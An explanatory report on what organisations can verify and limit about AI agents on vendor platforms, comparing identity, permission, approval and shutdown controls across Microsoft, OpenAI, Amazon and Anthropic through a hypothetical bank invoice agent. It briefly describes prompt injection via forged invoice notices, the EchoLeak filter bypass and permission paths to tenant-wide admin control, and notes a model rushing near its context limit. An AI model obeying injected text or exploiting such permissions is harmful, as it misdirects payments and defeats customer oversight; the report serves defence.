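# What customers can verify and constrain about AI agents running on vendor platforms

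## What does a customer hand over when an AI agent runs on a vendor's platform?

An AI agent is a model that software runs in a loop, letting it call tools and act on other systems. The model itself only produces text. The software, called the harness, builds the prompt, carries out any tool call the model writes, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats until the task ends. Organisations use agents to write code, answer customers and process paperwork, and many run them on a vendor platform, which is infrastructure that the vendor operates. The vendor then controls the model, often the harness, and much of the record of what the agent did, while the customer is responsible for the results.

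Vendors took over these parts gradually. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the interface the company opened to developers in 2023 took a prompt and returned a completion, and developers built everything else. Anthropic later released its own harness for developers to run. With its newer service, Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic runs the harness itself.

In a hypothetical example, a bank gives an agent access to a shared mailbox that receives suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice, looks up the matching purchase order in the purchasing system, and drafts a payment that a clerk must release. The mailbox, the purchasing system and the payment system are the agent's target systems. It reaches each one through a connector, a component that links the agent to one outside system.

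Real products come close to this. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent inside Business Central, the company's accounting and operations software, that monitors a mailbox, extracts details from PDF invoices and prepares drafts for a person to review. Version 27.3 added purchase order matching, according to Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent*. Microsoft's agent stops at the purchase invoice, while the bank's also drafts the payment.

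The bank hands over prices, account numbers and any other data that arrives in the mailbox. It also hands over some power to act, which an outsider may try to steer through prompt injection. For example, an attachment can contain text that the model treats as an instruction, such as a note that a supplier's account number has changed.

### Seven layers, three arrangements

How much the bank gives up depends on who runs each part: the model, its instructions, the harness, the connectors, the credentials for the target systems, the logs, and the underlying hardware.

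In the simplest arrangement, the agent comes built into a software product and the customer switches it on. Microsoft, for example, sets the Payables Agent's instructions in code that users cannot see and other companies cannot extend. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* lists what the customer controls: the mailbox, the people who may supervise the agent, whether someone must review incoming emails first, and the agent's permissions. Microsoft locks the default permission set, but an administrator can copy it, edit the copy to narrow the agent's access, and assign that instead.

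On a hosted agent service, the customer designs the agent and the vendor runs it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the customer chooses the model, writes the system prompt (the standing instructions) and picks the tools, and Anthropic runs the harness, the software that operates the agent's loop. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared the limit on how much text it could hold, so its engineers added resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did not rush in this way, so the resets were no longer needed. Anthropic reasonably cites this as a reason to let it maintain the harness, but it also means that part of an agent can change while the customer's settings stay the same.

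The customer can instead run its own harness and call the vendor's model over the network. Any action the model requests then has to pass through the bank's own code, which can block a tool call before it reaches the payment system. But the bank has to build that code and retune it as models change.

The table shows who controls each layer. The row on instructions draws on the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security. The other rows are based mainly on how Microsoft and Anthropic run their services, and other vendors will differ in places.

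| Layer | Agent built into a software product | Agent on a hosted agent service | Customer-run harness calling a vendor's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor chooses and runs it | Customer picks from the vendor's list; vendor runs it | Customer picks from the vendor's list; vendor runs it |
| Instructions | Vendor writes them; customer adjusts settings | Customer writes the system prompt; vendor writes the planning and tool-calling prompts | Customer writes all except the model provider's built-in safety prompts |
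| Harness | Vendor | Vendor runs it; customer configures it | Customer |
| Connectors | Vendor builds them; customer points them at its systems | Customer selects or supplies them; vendor's harness calls them | Customer |
| Credentials | Customer grants the rights; vendor's software uses them | Customer grants the rights; vendor can store the tokens | Customer grants the rights and keeps the tokens |
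| Logs | Vendor's product records the steps and shows the customer a selection | Vendor stores the full session; customer can fetch it | Customer records the loop; vendor may keep its own record of requests |
| Hardware | Vendor | Vendor, or customer for the part that executes code | Customer for the harness, vendor for the model |

CoSAI's framework deals with accountability, which is different from control. Its principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. Yet its summary matrix marks the customer's part in the information, application and platform layers as "shared" in three of four operating models, which gives a bank little help in working out who is accountable after an incident. CoSAI's breakdown by type of prompt is more useful because it names the accountable party for each type.

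The vendor also decides what a customer can adjust. Microsoft notes that an AI provider may expose security controls as settings "as appropriate". The same guidance recommends that organisations start with ready-made products because they require the least expertise, though these products also give customers the least control.

Some services combine these arrangements. A customer of Claude Managed Agents can host the sandbox, the isolated space where the agent's code runs, on its own machines, so Anthropic never receives the working files in bulk. Anthropic still runs the loop and keeps the session history.

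### Tokens, scopes and whose rights the agent uses

Giving the agent a password to the bank's mailbox would create two problems, both described in IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The bank could not cut off one service without changing the password for every service that has it, and a breach at any of them would expose everything the password protects.

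An access token avoids this. It is a credential that a target system accepts as proof that the caller may do certain things, usually for a limited time. An authorisation server issues the token after the data's owner or an administrator approves, and the connector attaches it to each request. The target system checks the token, then serves or refuses the request.

A token's scope is the named set of actions or data that the token permits. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* gives these examples: Calendars.Read lets an application read a user's calendar, Calendars.ReadWrite lets it also make changes, and Mail.Send lets it send mail as the user. The invoice agent needs to read mail but has no obvious need to send it.

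The same scope can expose different data depending on whether the agent has delegated or app-only access. Under delegated access, the agent acts for a particular user and cannot exceed that user's rights. Under app-only access, it acts in its own name with no user present. In Microsoft's example, the delegated version of the Files.Read.All permission lets an agent read the files that the signed-in user can already open, while the application version lets it read every file in the organisation's Microsoft account. Usually only an administrator can approve the application version, but there is a strong reason to use it for tasks such as processing invoices overnight, when nobody is signed in.

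One agent can combine both patterns. The Payables Agent runs in the context of the employee who activated it, and that employee needs full access to the mailbox. But Microsoft explains that inside Business Central, the agent has its own user account and permissions. An account created for an agent, separate from any person's, is called an agent identity.

Who holds the tokens also matters. Anthropic offers hosted customers a vault that keeps tokens out of the sandbox, so that an injected instruction cannot make the model read them there. A proxy decrypts each token when a tool call needs it. This is a good defence against instructions hidden in an invoice, but it gives less protection against a breach of the vendor, because the vendor's systems must be able to decrypt the tokens to use them.

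### The record, and the promise to keep none

An audit log records who or what took each action, when, and on which data. Microsoft says that every change the Payables Agent makes in Business Central carries the agent's user ID, just as a clerk's changes carry the clerk's ID. Claude Managed Agents keeps a fuller record, an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, on Anthropic's servers.

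Logs of this kind cover only what happens on the vendor's platform. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed technology company whose agents on four business platforms passed work to one another. Each platform's permissions passed review. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which sales commissions exceeded the margin on the deal. Acciarri and Sullivan work for the consultancy PwC, which sells help with this problem, but their explanation that no single platform held the whole transaction is plausible.

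Many customers want the vendor to keep no record of their data. Zero data retention is a vendor's commitment not to store prompts and responses after processing them, subject to stated exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls it "a clear promise" to eligible customers. Without it, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, and these may contain the customer's prompts. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and even then the company keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years.

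Whether a customer can get zero data retention also depends on who runs the agent's harness. Anthropic offers it for direct calls to its models but not for Managed Agents, even when the sandbox runs on the customer's own machines. OpenAI also lists its agents endpoint as ineligible. The vendor has to store some data to keep track of a hosted agent's progress through a task. With either vendor, then, a bank that wants zero data retention for its invoice agent has to run the harness itself. Data that the agent's connectors send to other companies' servers falls under those companies' policies.

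### Constraining an agent and verifying a claim

Customers constrain an agent when they make an action impossible or subject to someone's approval. Verifying a claim means having grounds to believe it, for instance that the vendor has deleted last month's prompts. A customer can do one without the other. If the bank's payment system won't release money on the agent's token, no payment goes out without a clerk, whichever model is running and whatever its instructions say. This constrains the agent, but the bank has verified nothing about it. The bank may also be able to verify from a complete session log that the agent opened a confidential letter in the mailbox, but too late to prevent it.

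Constraints have limits. The agent can still draft a payment to the wrong account, and a clerk who approves hundreds a day may approve it without checking. The bank can see the refusal when its own payment system rejects a request, but if the rule is a checkbox in the vendor's console, the bank relies on the vendor's software to enforce it and needs some reason to believe that it does.

Those grounds come in four kinds. The most direct is the customer's own observation. The bank can read the logs of systems it runs, and it can email the agent a fake invoice and see what happens. This covers only the activity the bank can see, and the bank can learn little from a test about a harness the vendor has since updated.

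The customer relies on the vendor's statements, in documentation, contract terms and answers to security questionnaires, for most of what happens inside the platform. For example, a customer can't search the vendor's disks to confirm a promise of zero data retention. These statements vary in how much they commit to. Microsoft reports that it tested the Payables Agent for accuracy on 150 invoices and for safety on 240 cases, but gives no scores for either. Vendors also publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a model card carries no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

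A third-party auditor has access that the customer lacks and, ideally, no stake in the result. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell customers to obtain the provider's audit report or certificate and check it for gaps that matter to their own use. That check is easy to skip, but an audit of a vendor's data centres may not have covered the harness that runs the invoice agent.

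Cryptographic evidence lets the customer check a claim mathematically, without having to trust anyone for that step. In attestation, which IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes in general terms, hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and a remote party checks the statement. Such evidence is strong but narrow. Otsuka and colleagues point out that credentials for running software prove that the party at the other end of a connection is a trusted process, but not what that process will do next.

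### Why the customer rarely sets the format

A cautious bank usually cannot make every agent present a credential in the bank's format, or make every server send an attestation covering the items on the bank's list. This has more to do with how the services work than with vendors refusing to cooperate.

The issuer of an access token decides its format. OAuth, the standard behind the tokens described above, treats them as opaque to the caller, as IETF's *Resource Token Response Parameter* (2026) notes, so the connector passes them along without interpreting them. There is also no agreed format for agent identities that the bank could ask everyone to adopt. Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the products that issue and check these identities and found incompatible credential formats, with different authorities at the root of trust.

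Attestation evidence has to come from the machine being examined, which belongs to the vendor. That machine may well be serving other customers, who would not want one bank's measuring software running beside their data. It also holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Microsoft counts protecting the weights among the duties of whoever runs the AI platform, and a vendor has good reason to refuse the risk of running outside code near them. Vendors also sell one configuration to many buyers, so a special format for one bank is a separate version to build, test and keep secure for years.

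The bank has some control over the layers it runs itself. It can decide which tokens its own payment system accepts, provided the vendor's connector can supply them. It could go further by renting bare machines and loading a model with published weights, which would let it choose nearly everything above the hardware. CoSAI warns that the customer must then supply all the guardrails and monitoring itself.

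## What limits do vendors let customers set on an agent?

A customer can limit an agent through settings enforced by code or through instructions in the prompt. Software outside the model checks each action against the settings and blocks any they forbid. If a bank turns off its invoice agent's ability to send mail, the agent cannot send any, whatever the model writes. If the bank instead writes "Never send mail" in the system prompt, the model will usually comply, but it can misread the instruction or give more weight to one hidden in an attachment.

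An OpenAI plugin can bundle skills, which are written instructions for a task, with apps, which are connectors, and the two can look alike in a vendor's console. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, disabling an app blocks everything that depends on it, but the plugin's skills may stay installed.

Code enforces account permissions, lists of permitted actions, content restrictions, and approval prompts. The system prompt is only text, and so are the instructions people write in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little programming. The *Agent Control Field Guide* (2026), which Geordie, a seller of agent-security software, compiled from vendors' public documentation, reports that the names of a Copilot Studio agent's tools and topics influence its plans more than those instructions do.

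Prompt-injection filters run outside the model, but they can misclassify text. An attack using EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past Microsoft's filters and could leak data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft patched the flaw before it became public and reports no confirmed harm to customers. Geordie reports that Amazon's filter stopped an attack that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks had demonstrated on a group of cooperating agents. Such filters are worth turning on, but a bank shouldn't rely on them to protect payments.

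It is less clear whether the Custom Rules for dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026, are instructions or enforced limits. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) presents these rules as a way for users to set preferences, and lists a separate check before a dot acts. A cautious customer would treat a Custom Rule as an instruction until a test shows that the platform blocks the forbidden action.

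### How Entra Agent ID builds an agent's account

Microsoft's most developed controls concern identity. Each organisation keeps its Microsoft accounts in its own section, called a tenant, of a directory called Entra. Entra Agent ID adds account types for agents.

If the bank built its invoice agent this way, a developer would start with a blueprint, a template that holds the credentials for signing in and lists the permissions that agents of this type need. A blueprint principal represents the blueprint inside the bank's tenant. Under this principal, the bank would have agent identities, the accounts that individual agents use to reach other systems. It might have one for domestic suppliers and another for foreign ones. The bank can also add an agent user, a second account that behaves much like an employee's.

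The credentials stay on the blueprint. When an agent needs access, the blueprint signs in and obtains a token for that agent identity. The agent identity then exchanges that token for an access token to the target system. Compass Security, a security testing company that examined the design in May 2026, points out that someone who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to act as any agent created from it.

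An administrator can grant permissions to each agent identity separately or let the agents inherit them. Agents inherit a permission only if the blueprint lists it as inheritable and an administrator consents to it on the blueprint principal. A setting called "allAllowed" makes every permission for a given service inheritable, so whatever an administrator later approves for that service passes to all the agents. Compass Security found that inherited permissions don't show up on the agent identity. An administrator who looks only at the agent's account could therefore think the agent has no access when it can read every group in the tenant.

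A blueprint that belongs to another company needs more care. A software supplier can keep the blueprint and its credentials in its own tenant and ask the bank only for consent. In Compass Security's tests, a blueprint principal could always create new agents in the customer's tenant, even when the portal showed no such permission. If the blueprint allows inheritance, those agents inherit the permissions the bank approved. The bank therefore relies on the supplier to protect a credential that the bank can't see.

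### What even an administrator cannot grant

Microsoft doesn't let customers assign certain roles to agents, including Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator. Microsoft's reason is that these roles are based on the assumption that a careful human will hold them, while an agent can delete users or change security settings quickly and at scale.

Microsoft also blocks some permissions in Graph, the interface that software uses to reach mail, files and accounts in Microsoft 365. An agent cannot receive full control over all applications, all user accounts or all role assignments. It can still receive permission to read a user's mail on that user's behalf, or to read every profile in the organisation.

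In a June 2026 copy of its documentation, Microsoft listed more than 80 roles that agents could hold, including Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator. People with these roles manage the whole organisation's email, document storage and chat. The list also included the administrator role for Business Central, where the Payables Agent works. Above the list, however, Microsoft wrote that agents could hold "only lower privileged roles (such as a reader role)".

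Compass Security tested the blocks by trying to assign agents 1,041 permissions across 79 services. Microsoft blocked 97 and allowed 944. Compass Security classified six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous. One of them, Application.ReadUpdate.All, closely resembles a blocked permission and still lets its holder add credentials to other applications. Another lets an agent assign roles, and Compass Security showed that someone controlling such an agent could use this permission to become a Global Administrator.

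An administrator still has to grant these permissions, so the main dangers are hurried approvals and people who gain control of an agent later. But a customer who reads that Microsoft blocks high-privilege access could easily assume that it blocks all such access.

They don't appear to cover Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, which has its own roles. Compass Security found no restriction on assigning Azure roles to agents, including Owner, which gives full control of the resources it covers. Microsoft advises customers to give an agent a narrow role on a single resource, such as permission to read one store of encryption keys, but leaves it to customers to do this.

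Microsoft does not seem to have closed this gap since. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists no new restriction on Azure roles up to early November 2026, though it would not include undocumented changes. The log does show that Microsoft now allows custom roles for agents, which it used to forbid. A careful customer can therefore create a narrower role than any that Microsoft supplies.

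### Policies that miss some of the agent's work

Conditional Access is the part of Entra that determines whether to issue a token, based on the requester, the resource requested and the conditions of the request. The bank could write a policy that blocks the invoice agent outside approved networks, or whenever Entra rates the agent's behaviour as risky.

According to EntraDiff, Microsoft now states that policies aimed at an agent identity do not apply when the agent works on behalf of a signed-in user. Entra treats the user as the one making the request, so the bank needs a policy for the user instead. Policies written for users do not apply to agent users, even if the administrator has selected all users, so the administrator must select agents explicitly.

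Microsoft added these statements as clarifications, and the log contains no later reversal. The design is consistent because each policy applies to the account named in the token. But one agent can use several accounts. Microsoft describes three patterns in Microsoft 365, in which the agent acts for a user, as an application, or with its own user account. It calls access through the agent's own user account "persistent" and "accumulative". A bank that wants to limit an agent everywhere has to find out which patterns the agent uses and write a policy for each.

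These policies also cost extra. Microsoft requires its Microsoft 365 E7 plan, or an Agent 365 licence plus one of two other products. Agent 365, Microsoft's control panel for agents, became generally available on 1 May (Microsoft, 2026). According to Virtualization Review's *License to Thrill... Meet Agent 365* (2026), the Agent 365 registry shows whether each agent is available or blocked, who can use it, and what data, tools and permissions it has. At launch, Agent 365's coverage of agents with their own credentials was still in preview.

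### Limiting tools and data

OpenAI attaches most of its limits to the connector rather than to an account for the agent. The administrator of a ChatGPT business workspace first decides which employees can use an app such as Outlook. Separate settings control which of the app's read and write actions are available and when ChatGPT must ask before using them. The connected service then applies its own permissions.

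Apps gain new actions over time, and an administrator can accept all of them, only those that read, or none. The choice doesn't affect actions that are already on. Some apps lack these settings, so the administrator can only allow or refuse the whole app.

OpenAI also lets customers limit what an action can contain. Its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes agents that employees build and share inside ChatGPT. Administrators can restrict the parameters that an action accepts across the whole workspace, and the person who builds an agent can add restrictions for that agent alone. A parameter is a value sent with an action, such as the recipient of an email. Restricting the recipient allows the agent to email the accounts department but nobody else, which an on-off switch for sending mail cannot do.

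Since October 2026, some customers can also restrict content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list new controls for Google Drive, Teams and Outlook in Enterprise workspaces where OpenAI has enabled them. How fine the control is depends on the app:

- In Google Drive, an administrator can block a whole shared drive but not a folder or a file.
- In Teams, an administrator can block a team and the channels it owns, but the same rule does not block ordinary private or meeting chats.
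- In Outlook, an administrator can exclude messages that carry a chosen sensitivity label, such as "confidential". OpenAI does not separately check the labels inside attached files.

Much of this precision exists only in OpenAI's software. When the bank connects Outlook, its Microsoft administrator grants permissions to OpenAI's application for the whole tenant, and one request can cover several apps. On the final screen, the administrator can only accept or refuse the selected permissions as a set. To remove a required permission, the bank must first switch off every action that depends on it.

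OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that if one of an employee's roles allows a feature, the employee keeps it even when another role has it set to "Off", so an administrator can't remove access just by adding a stricter role. The exception is Lockdown Mode, a role setting that can restrict network features even when ordinary roles allow them.

Dots carry more risk because they work without being asked. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never* that OpenAI gives each dot a cloud computer with a browser, and that plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. When a dot looks for ways to help in the background, it uses read-only tools, according to Reynar (2026) in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*. This prevents the dot from changing anything during this research, but it still takes in any text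 an outsider has sent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* lists guidance for administrators on managing access to dots, their connected apps, their messaging and what they can do on a computer.

Amazon's two agent services let customers set different limits. In the older one, Bedrock Agents Classic, a single role covers everything the agent does, according to Geordie. An attacker who steers the agent into one poorly restricted action gains all of that role's permissions. In the newer one, AgentCore, each agent has its own identity and can receive credentials limited to particular uses, and a gateway controls which tools it can reach.

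Anthropic gives the most detailed control to customers who run the harness themselves. Its Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, has 31 points at which the customer's own code can run. At one of these, just before a tool call, the code can block or change the call. Customers can also write rules that deny certain actions, and Geordie notes that these rules apply even in a mode that skips the other permission checks. Customers who use Claude Managed Agents are limited to the settings Anthropic exposes.

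### Who decides whether the agent must ask first

OpenAI lets administrators choose when ChatGPT must ask for approval. The strictest setting, "Always ask", requires permission both to read from an app and to change anything. A second setting lets ChatGPT read freely but requires it to ask before making changes. A third lets it carry out low-risk actions without asking, with OpenAI deciding which actions count as low-risk. For some apps, administrators can also allow all actions.

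These settings apply to conversations but not to OpenAI's shared workspace agents. The person who builds an agent decides when it must ask. By default it asks before every write action, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that the builder can change this to "Never ask" for some apps. Setting a whole workspace to "Always ask" therefore doesn't cover its agents, though a bank might reasonably assume that it does.

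The administrator can respond by limiting who may build and publish agents, or by switching off a write action for the whole workspace. In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that administrators control which actions are available in a workspace, but its later help page says the builder's settings determine which ones a workspace agent can use. Both can be true if the builder chooses from a list the administrator has already shortened. It would be sensible for a customer to test whether the administrator's setting holds by disabling an action and asking an agent to perform it.

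Microsoft, too, leaves much of the decision to builders. In Copilot Studio, they can add a step that pauses the agent until someone approves through Teams or Outlook. Foundry, Microsoft's service for developers, lets them require approval for each tool, but it has no general checkpoint that applies by default. Geordie also cites user reports, not controlled tests, that the approval requirement sometimes fails to carry over when one agent passes work to another. A bank with several cooperating agents should test the handover itself.

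In Amazon's older service, a customer can have the agent send a proposed action to the customer's application instead of carrying it out. The application can show the proposal to a clerk, who can correct an amount, for example, before the action is carried out. Amazon's built-in confirmation allows only approval or rejection. Customers have to turn on the return option for each group of actions.

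Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. Reynar describes an early tester whose dot noticed a missing invoice, prepared it, and sent it after he approved it. The tester knew the work and saw only one request. Extra requests about easily reversed actions would do little good for a clerk who already approves hundreds of requests a day.

Geordie rates the developer kits of Anthropic and OpenAI highest for the number of points at which a customer can intervene, and Microsoft's products lower. The ranking is more useful to an organisation with programmers than to an administrator choosing settings in ChatGPT, because Geordie rated OpenAI's developer kit rather than its workspace agents.

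### Stopping an agent

Microsoft lets an administrator disable one agent identity or the blueprint behind it. Simons, who led Microsoft's identity business at the time, wrote in *Surfing the AI Wave* (2025) that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents". A customer can test this by disabling a trial agent mid-task. Microsoft now warns that if a supplier's blueprint serves several customers, disabling it globally can also break agents in other tenants.

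Each agent can also have a sponsor, a person responsible for it. EntraDiff records that a sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or an administrator can turn it back on. This is a good arrangement in an emergency because the person closest to the agent can stop it but cannot overrule a later decision to keep it off.

Microsoft has a policy in preview for retiring forgotten agents. If an administrator turns it on, it warns the owner after 60 days without activity, disables the agent's identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. The policy would not affect a forgotten agent that still runs every night.

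OpenAI lets a customer's administrators unpublish or delete a workspace agent from the console or through an API. They can also withdraw the permission that lets scheduled tasks start in response to an event, such as a new email. This permission is off by default in Enterprise workspaces. Withdrawing it stops the affected tasks from processing new events, though they may not pause until their next run. Changes to roles can take up to five minutes to take effect.

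As of April 2026, OpenAI offered spending limits for workspaces and roles, but not for individual agents. A per-agent cap would stop an agent stuck in a loop without anybody having to notice first.

None of these controls reverses what the agent has already done. OpenAI advises customers to decide how they will undo an agent's changes before deploying it widely.

### What stays with the vendor

Vendors also control the settings. Customers can't edit Microsoft's list of blocked roles, which Microsoft says will change over time. To keep staff from connecting their company accounts to a personal ChatGPT workspace, a customer has to ask OpenAI's support team to enable a restriction. The restriction covers only certain apps and leaves existing connections in place.

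Vendors can also change defaults on their own schedule. OpenAI announced that its Word add-in would be on by default from 1 October 2026, though administrators can turn it off. In September, Microsoft began automatically moving Copilot Studio agents that lacked an agent identity to Entra Agent ID. Amazon closed its older service to new agents in July. Some of these changes improve security, but each can make a customer's last review outdated.

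The table compares the controls as they stood in late 2026. The entries for Amazon and for Anthropic's developer kit rely on Geordie.

| Platform | Does the agent have its own identity? | Limits on tools and data | Approval before an action | How to stop it | What the customer cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Entra Agent ID, Copilot Studio, Agent 365) | Yes, with an optional user account | Roles and permissions for one agent or a whole blueprint | Builder adds it | Disable the agent identity or its blueprint | The list of blocked roles and permissions |
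| OpenAI workspace agents | Uses the end user's account or a shared one | Actions, their parameters and some content | On by default for writing; builder can turn it off for some apps | Unpublish or delete it | The permissions that each action requires |
| OpenAI dots | A person's first dot acts on that person's behalf | Administrators manage connected apps and computer use | Required for sensitive actions | Administrators manage access | The agent's computer belongs to OpenAI |
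| Amazon Bedrock | Yes in AgentCore; one role per agent in Classic | Gateway and limited credentials in AgentCore; action groups in Classic | Optional for each action group in Classic | Application can decline actions returned to it | Classic accepts no new agents |
| Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | Uses credentials that the customer supplies | Denial rules, the customer's own code and network restrictions | Customer's code can require it for any tool call | Customer ends the program | Customer's code cannot step in when Anthropic's servers trim the context |

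### The invoice agent in an OpenAI workspace

Suppose the bank builds its invoice agent as an OpenAI workspace agent. The agent has to run overnight, when no employee is signed in, so the bank chooses an agent-owned connection. OpenAI recommends using a service account for this, meaning an account that doesn't belong to any individual. The bank gives that account access to the invoice mailbox and no other.

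The agent needs only the read actions in the Outlook app. If the administrator disables the write actions for the whole workspace, no employee can send mail through ChatGPT. The builder can instead leave the write actions out of this one agent, which doesn't affect other employees but relies on the builder getting it right. The bank can reduce that risk by letting only a small group build agents or publish them with shared connections. An employee with several roles gets the permissions of all of them, so the bank must check that no role held by anyone outside the group grants these permissions.

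The bank then excludes messages labelled "confidential" and follows OpenAI's advice to test one permitted message and one restricted one. It should also test an unlabelled email with a confidential file attached, because most invoices arrive as attachments and the exclusion may well let such an email through.

The purchasing and payment systems probably need custom apps, which OpenAI does not verify. The bank can write the connector to allow only looking up a purchase order and creating a draft payment, so the agent cannot request the release of a payment.

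The builder must also decide whether the agent should ask before creating each draft. Nobody is there to answer at night, and a clerk has to release every payment anyway. "Never ask" is therefore defensible for this action, provided the payment system itself enforces the clerk's approval. If the bank later adds an action that changes a supplier's details, that action should always require approval.

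In an emergency, the administrator should know how to unpublish the agent and how to disable its service account in Microsoft's directory. Disabling the account cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox without relying on OpenAI's console.

The remaining risk is a forged notice of a new account number. The bank can instruct the agent to distrust such notices, but the model still reads the forged text, which could influence it. A restriction on parameters would be a stronger protection if it can hold a list of approved account numbers. Otherwise, the bank's connector can compare the account number in each draft with the one on record for the supplier and reject any draft where they differ.

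## How narrowly can an agent's access be drawn, and who enforces the boundary?

The bank's invoice agent works under its own account at night. During the day, a clerk might ask it whether a supplier's invoice has arrived, and the agent should then be able to read only the mail that this clerk may read. The identity provider, where the bank's employees sign in, and the mail service enforce that limit from outside the agent.

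### One request to the mailbox

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes the steps for an agent built on Entra Agent ID, with Entra as the identity provider. Consent comes first, perhaps weeks before the clerk asks the agent for anything. An agent identity cannot open the consent screen that many applications show on first use, so an administrator grants the agent's blueprint permission to read mail. The agent inherits that permission, and the clerk may never see the list of permissions.

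When the clerk signs in to the chat application, Entra gives the application a user token whose audience (the party that may accept it) is the blueprint. The application sends the token with the clerk's question. The blueprint then signs in as usual to get a second token, for the agent identity.

The agent identity sends both tokens to Entra and asks for access to mail. Entra checks that the clerk's token names this blueprint as its audience and that the second token belongs to this agent. Entra issues an on-behalf-of token, an access token that lets the agent act for the clerk, only if both checks pass. According to TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for agents, this exchange preserves the user's identity and shows which agent acted.

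The connector sends the new token to the mail service, which checks whether the clerk may open the mailbox before returning any messages. The service can refuse even if an administrator has approved mail access for the agent. An answer on Microsoft's developer forum describes the same behaviour in a different service, where an application with an administrator's consent could not list an organisation's registered devices until a user with an administrator role signed in.

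The agent can also keep working after the clerk logs off, because Microsoft supports refresh tokens for background work. These are credentials that the agent can exchange for new access tokens without the clerk signing in again.

### The intersection rule

Microsoft describes an application's effective permissions under delegated access as the "least privileged intersection" of the permissions granted to it and the user's own privileges. The target system can add conditions. Some data in Microsoft 365, for example, requires Microsoft Graph permissions and a suitable role as well. With ∩ standing for "only what appears in both", the rule is:

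- **Delegated access** = scopes granted ∩ the user's rights ∩ the target system's policy
- **App-only access** = permissions granted ∩ the target system's policy

Suppose the bank has 400 mailboxes and the clerk can open three. An agent with delegated permission to read every mailbox its user can open can read those three. If the agent has the app-only version of that permission instead, the clerk's rights no longer limit it, and it can read all 400 unless the mail service has a policy that restricts it.

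The rule also means that an agent inherits any excess in the user's rights. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* explains that the consent process controls what an application may do, but not what the user may do. Employees often keep access to files and mailboxes from previous roles that they never look at. An agent searching on their behalf may well read them, so a customer should remove access its employees don't need before it relies on delegated access.

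A customer also has to check every route to the data. Microsoft warns administrators that other authorisation systems, including Exchange's own roles, may grant access to sensitive information. In Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, administrators can use those roles to confine an app-only agent to chosen mailboxes. But any organisation-wide permission the agent has in Entra still applies, so the administrator has to withdraw it for the narrower role to have any effect.

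### Why the target system sets the finest limit

Suppose a mail service's only scope for reading is "read this user's mail", but the bank wants its agent to read only invoices from one supplier. Neither an agent platform nor the identity provider can issue a token that imposes that limit. If someone wrote "invoices from this supplier only" into a token, the mail service would ignore the words or reject the token, because it has no rule for interpreting them.

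The agent's vendor can filter messages in its own software, as OpenAI does with Outlook's sensitivity labels. This helps against mistakes by the model. But the token still gives access to the whole mailbox, so anyone who steals it can call the mail service directly and avoid the filter.

The bank can get closer to the limit it wants by moving the data. If a mail rule sends one supplier's invoices to a separate mailbox, permission to read that mailbox is almost the same as permission to read that supplier's invoices. This is practical for a few sensitive suppliers, but separate mailboxes for hundreds would be a nuisance to maintain. A forged sender address might also still get a message into the wrong mailbox.

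The bank can define the scopes on systems it runs itself. Kovalenko (2026), in *Securing an MCP Server on ASP.NET Core*, builds a server that connects an expenses system to a corporate assistant. In the careless version, the server checks only that a caller has signed in, so software that should only read receipts can also approve payments. The better version has separate scopes for reading and approving, and checks the approval scope when the request arrives and again just before the approval takes effect. The bank could do the same for looking up purchase orders and drafting payments.

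### Ways to request a narrower token

Even when a target system supports fine limits, an agent needs a way to request them. OAuth token exchange, a 2020 IETF standard, lets software trade one token for another with a different audience or fewer scopes. If the invoice agent passes part of its work to a helper agent, it could obtain a token that limits the helper to looking up purchase orders. Identra's *What is the OAuth on-behalf-of flow for AI agents?* distinguishes this broader standard from the on-behalf-of flow, Microsoft's own implementation of delegated access.

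A token exchange doesn't automatically produce a narrower token, because the authorisation server decides what to issue. Otsuka and colleagues say that each hand-over must narrow the permitted actions. They found that OAuth handles a single hand-over well, but no deployed standard lets a target system verify a chain of several hand-overs.

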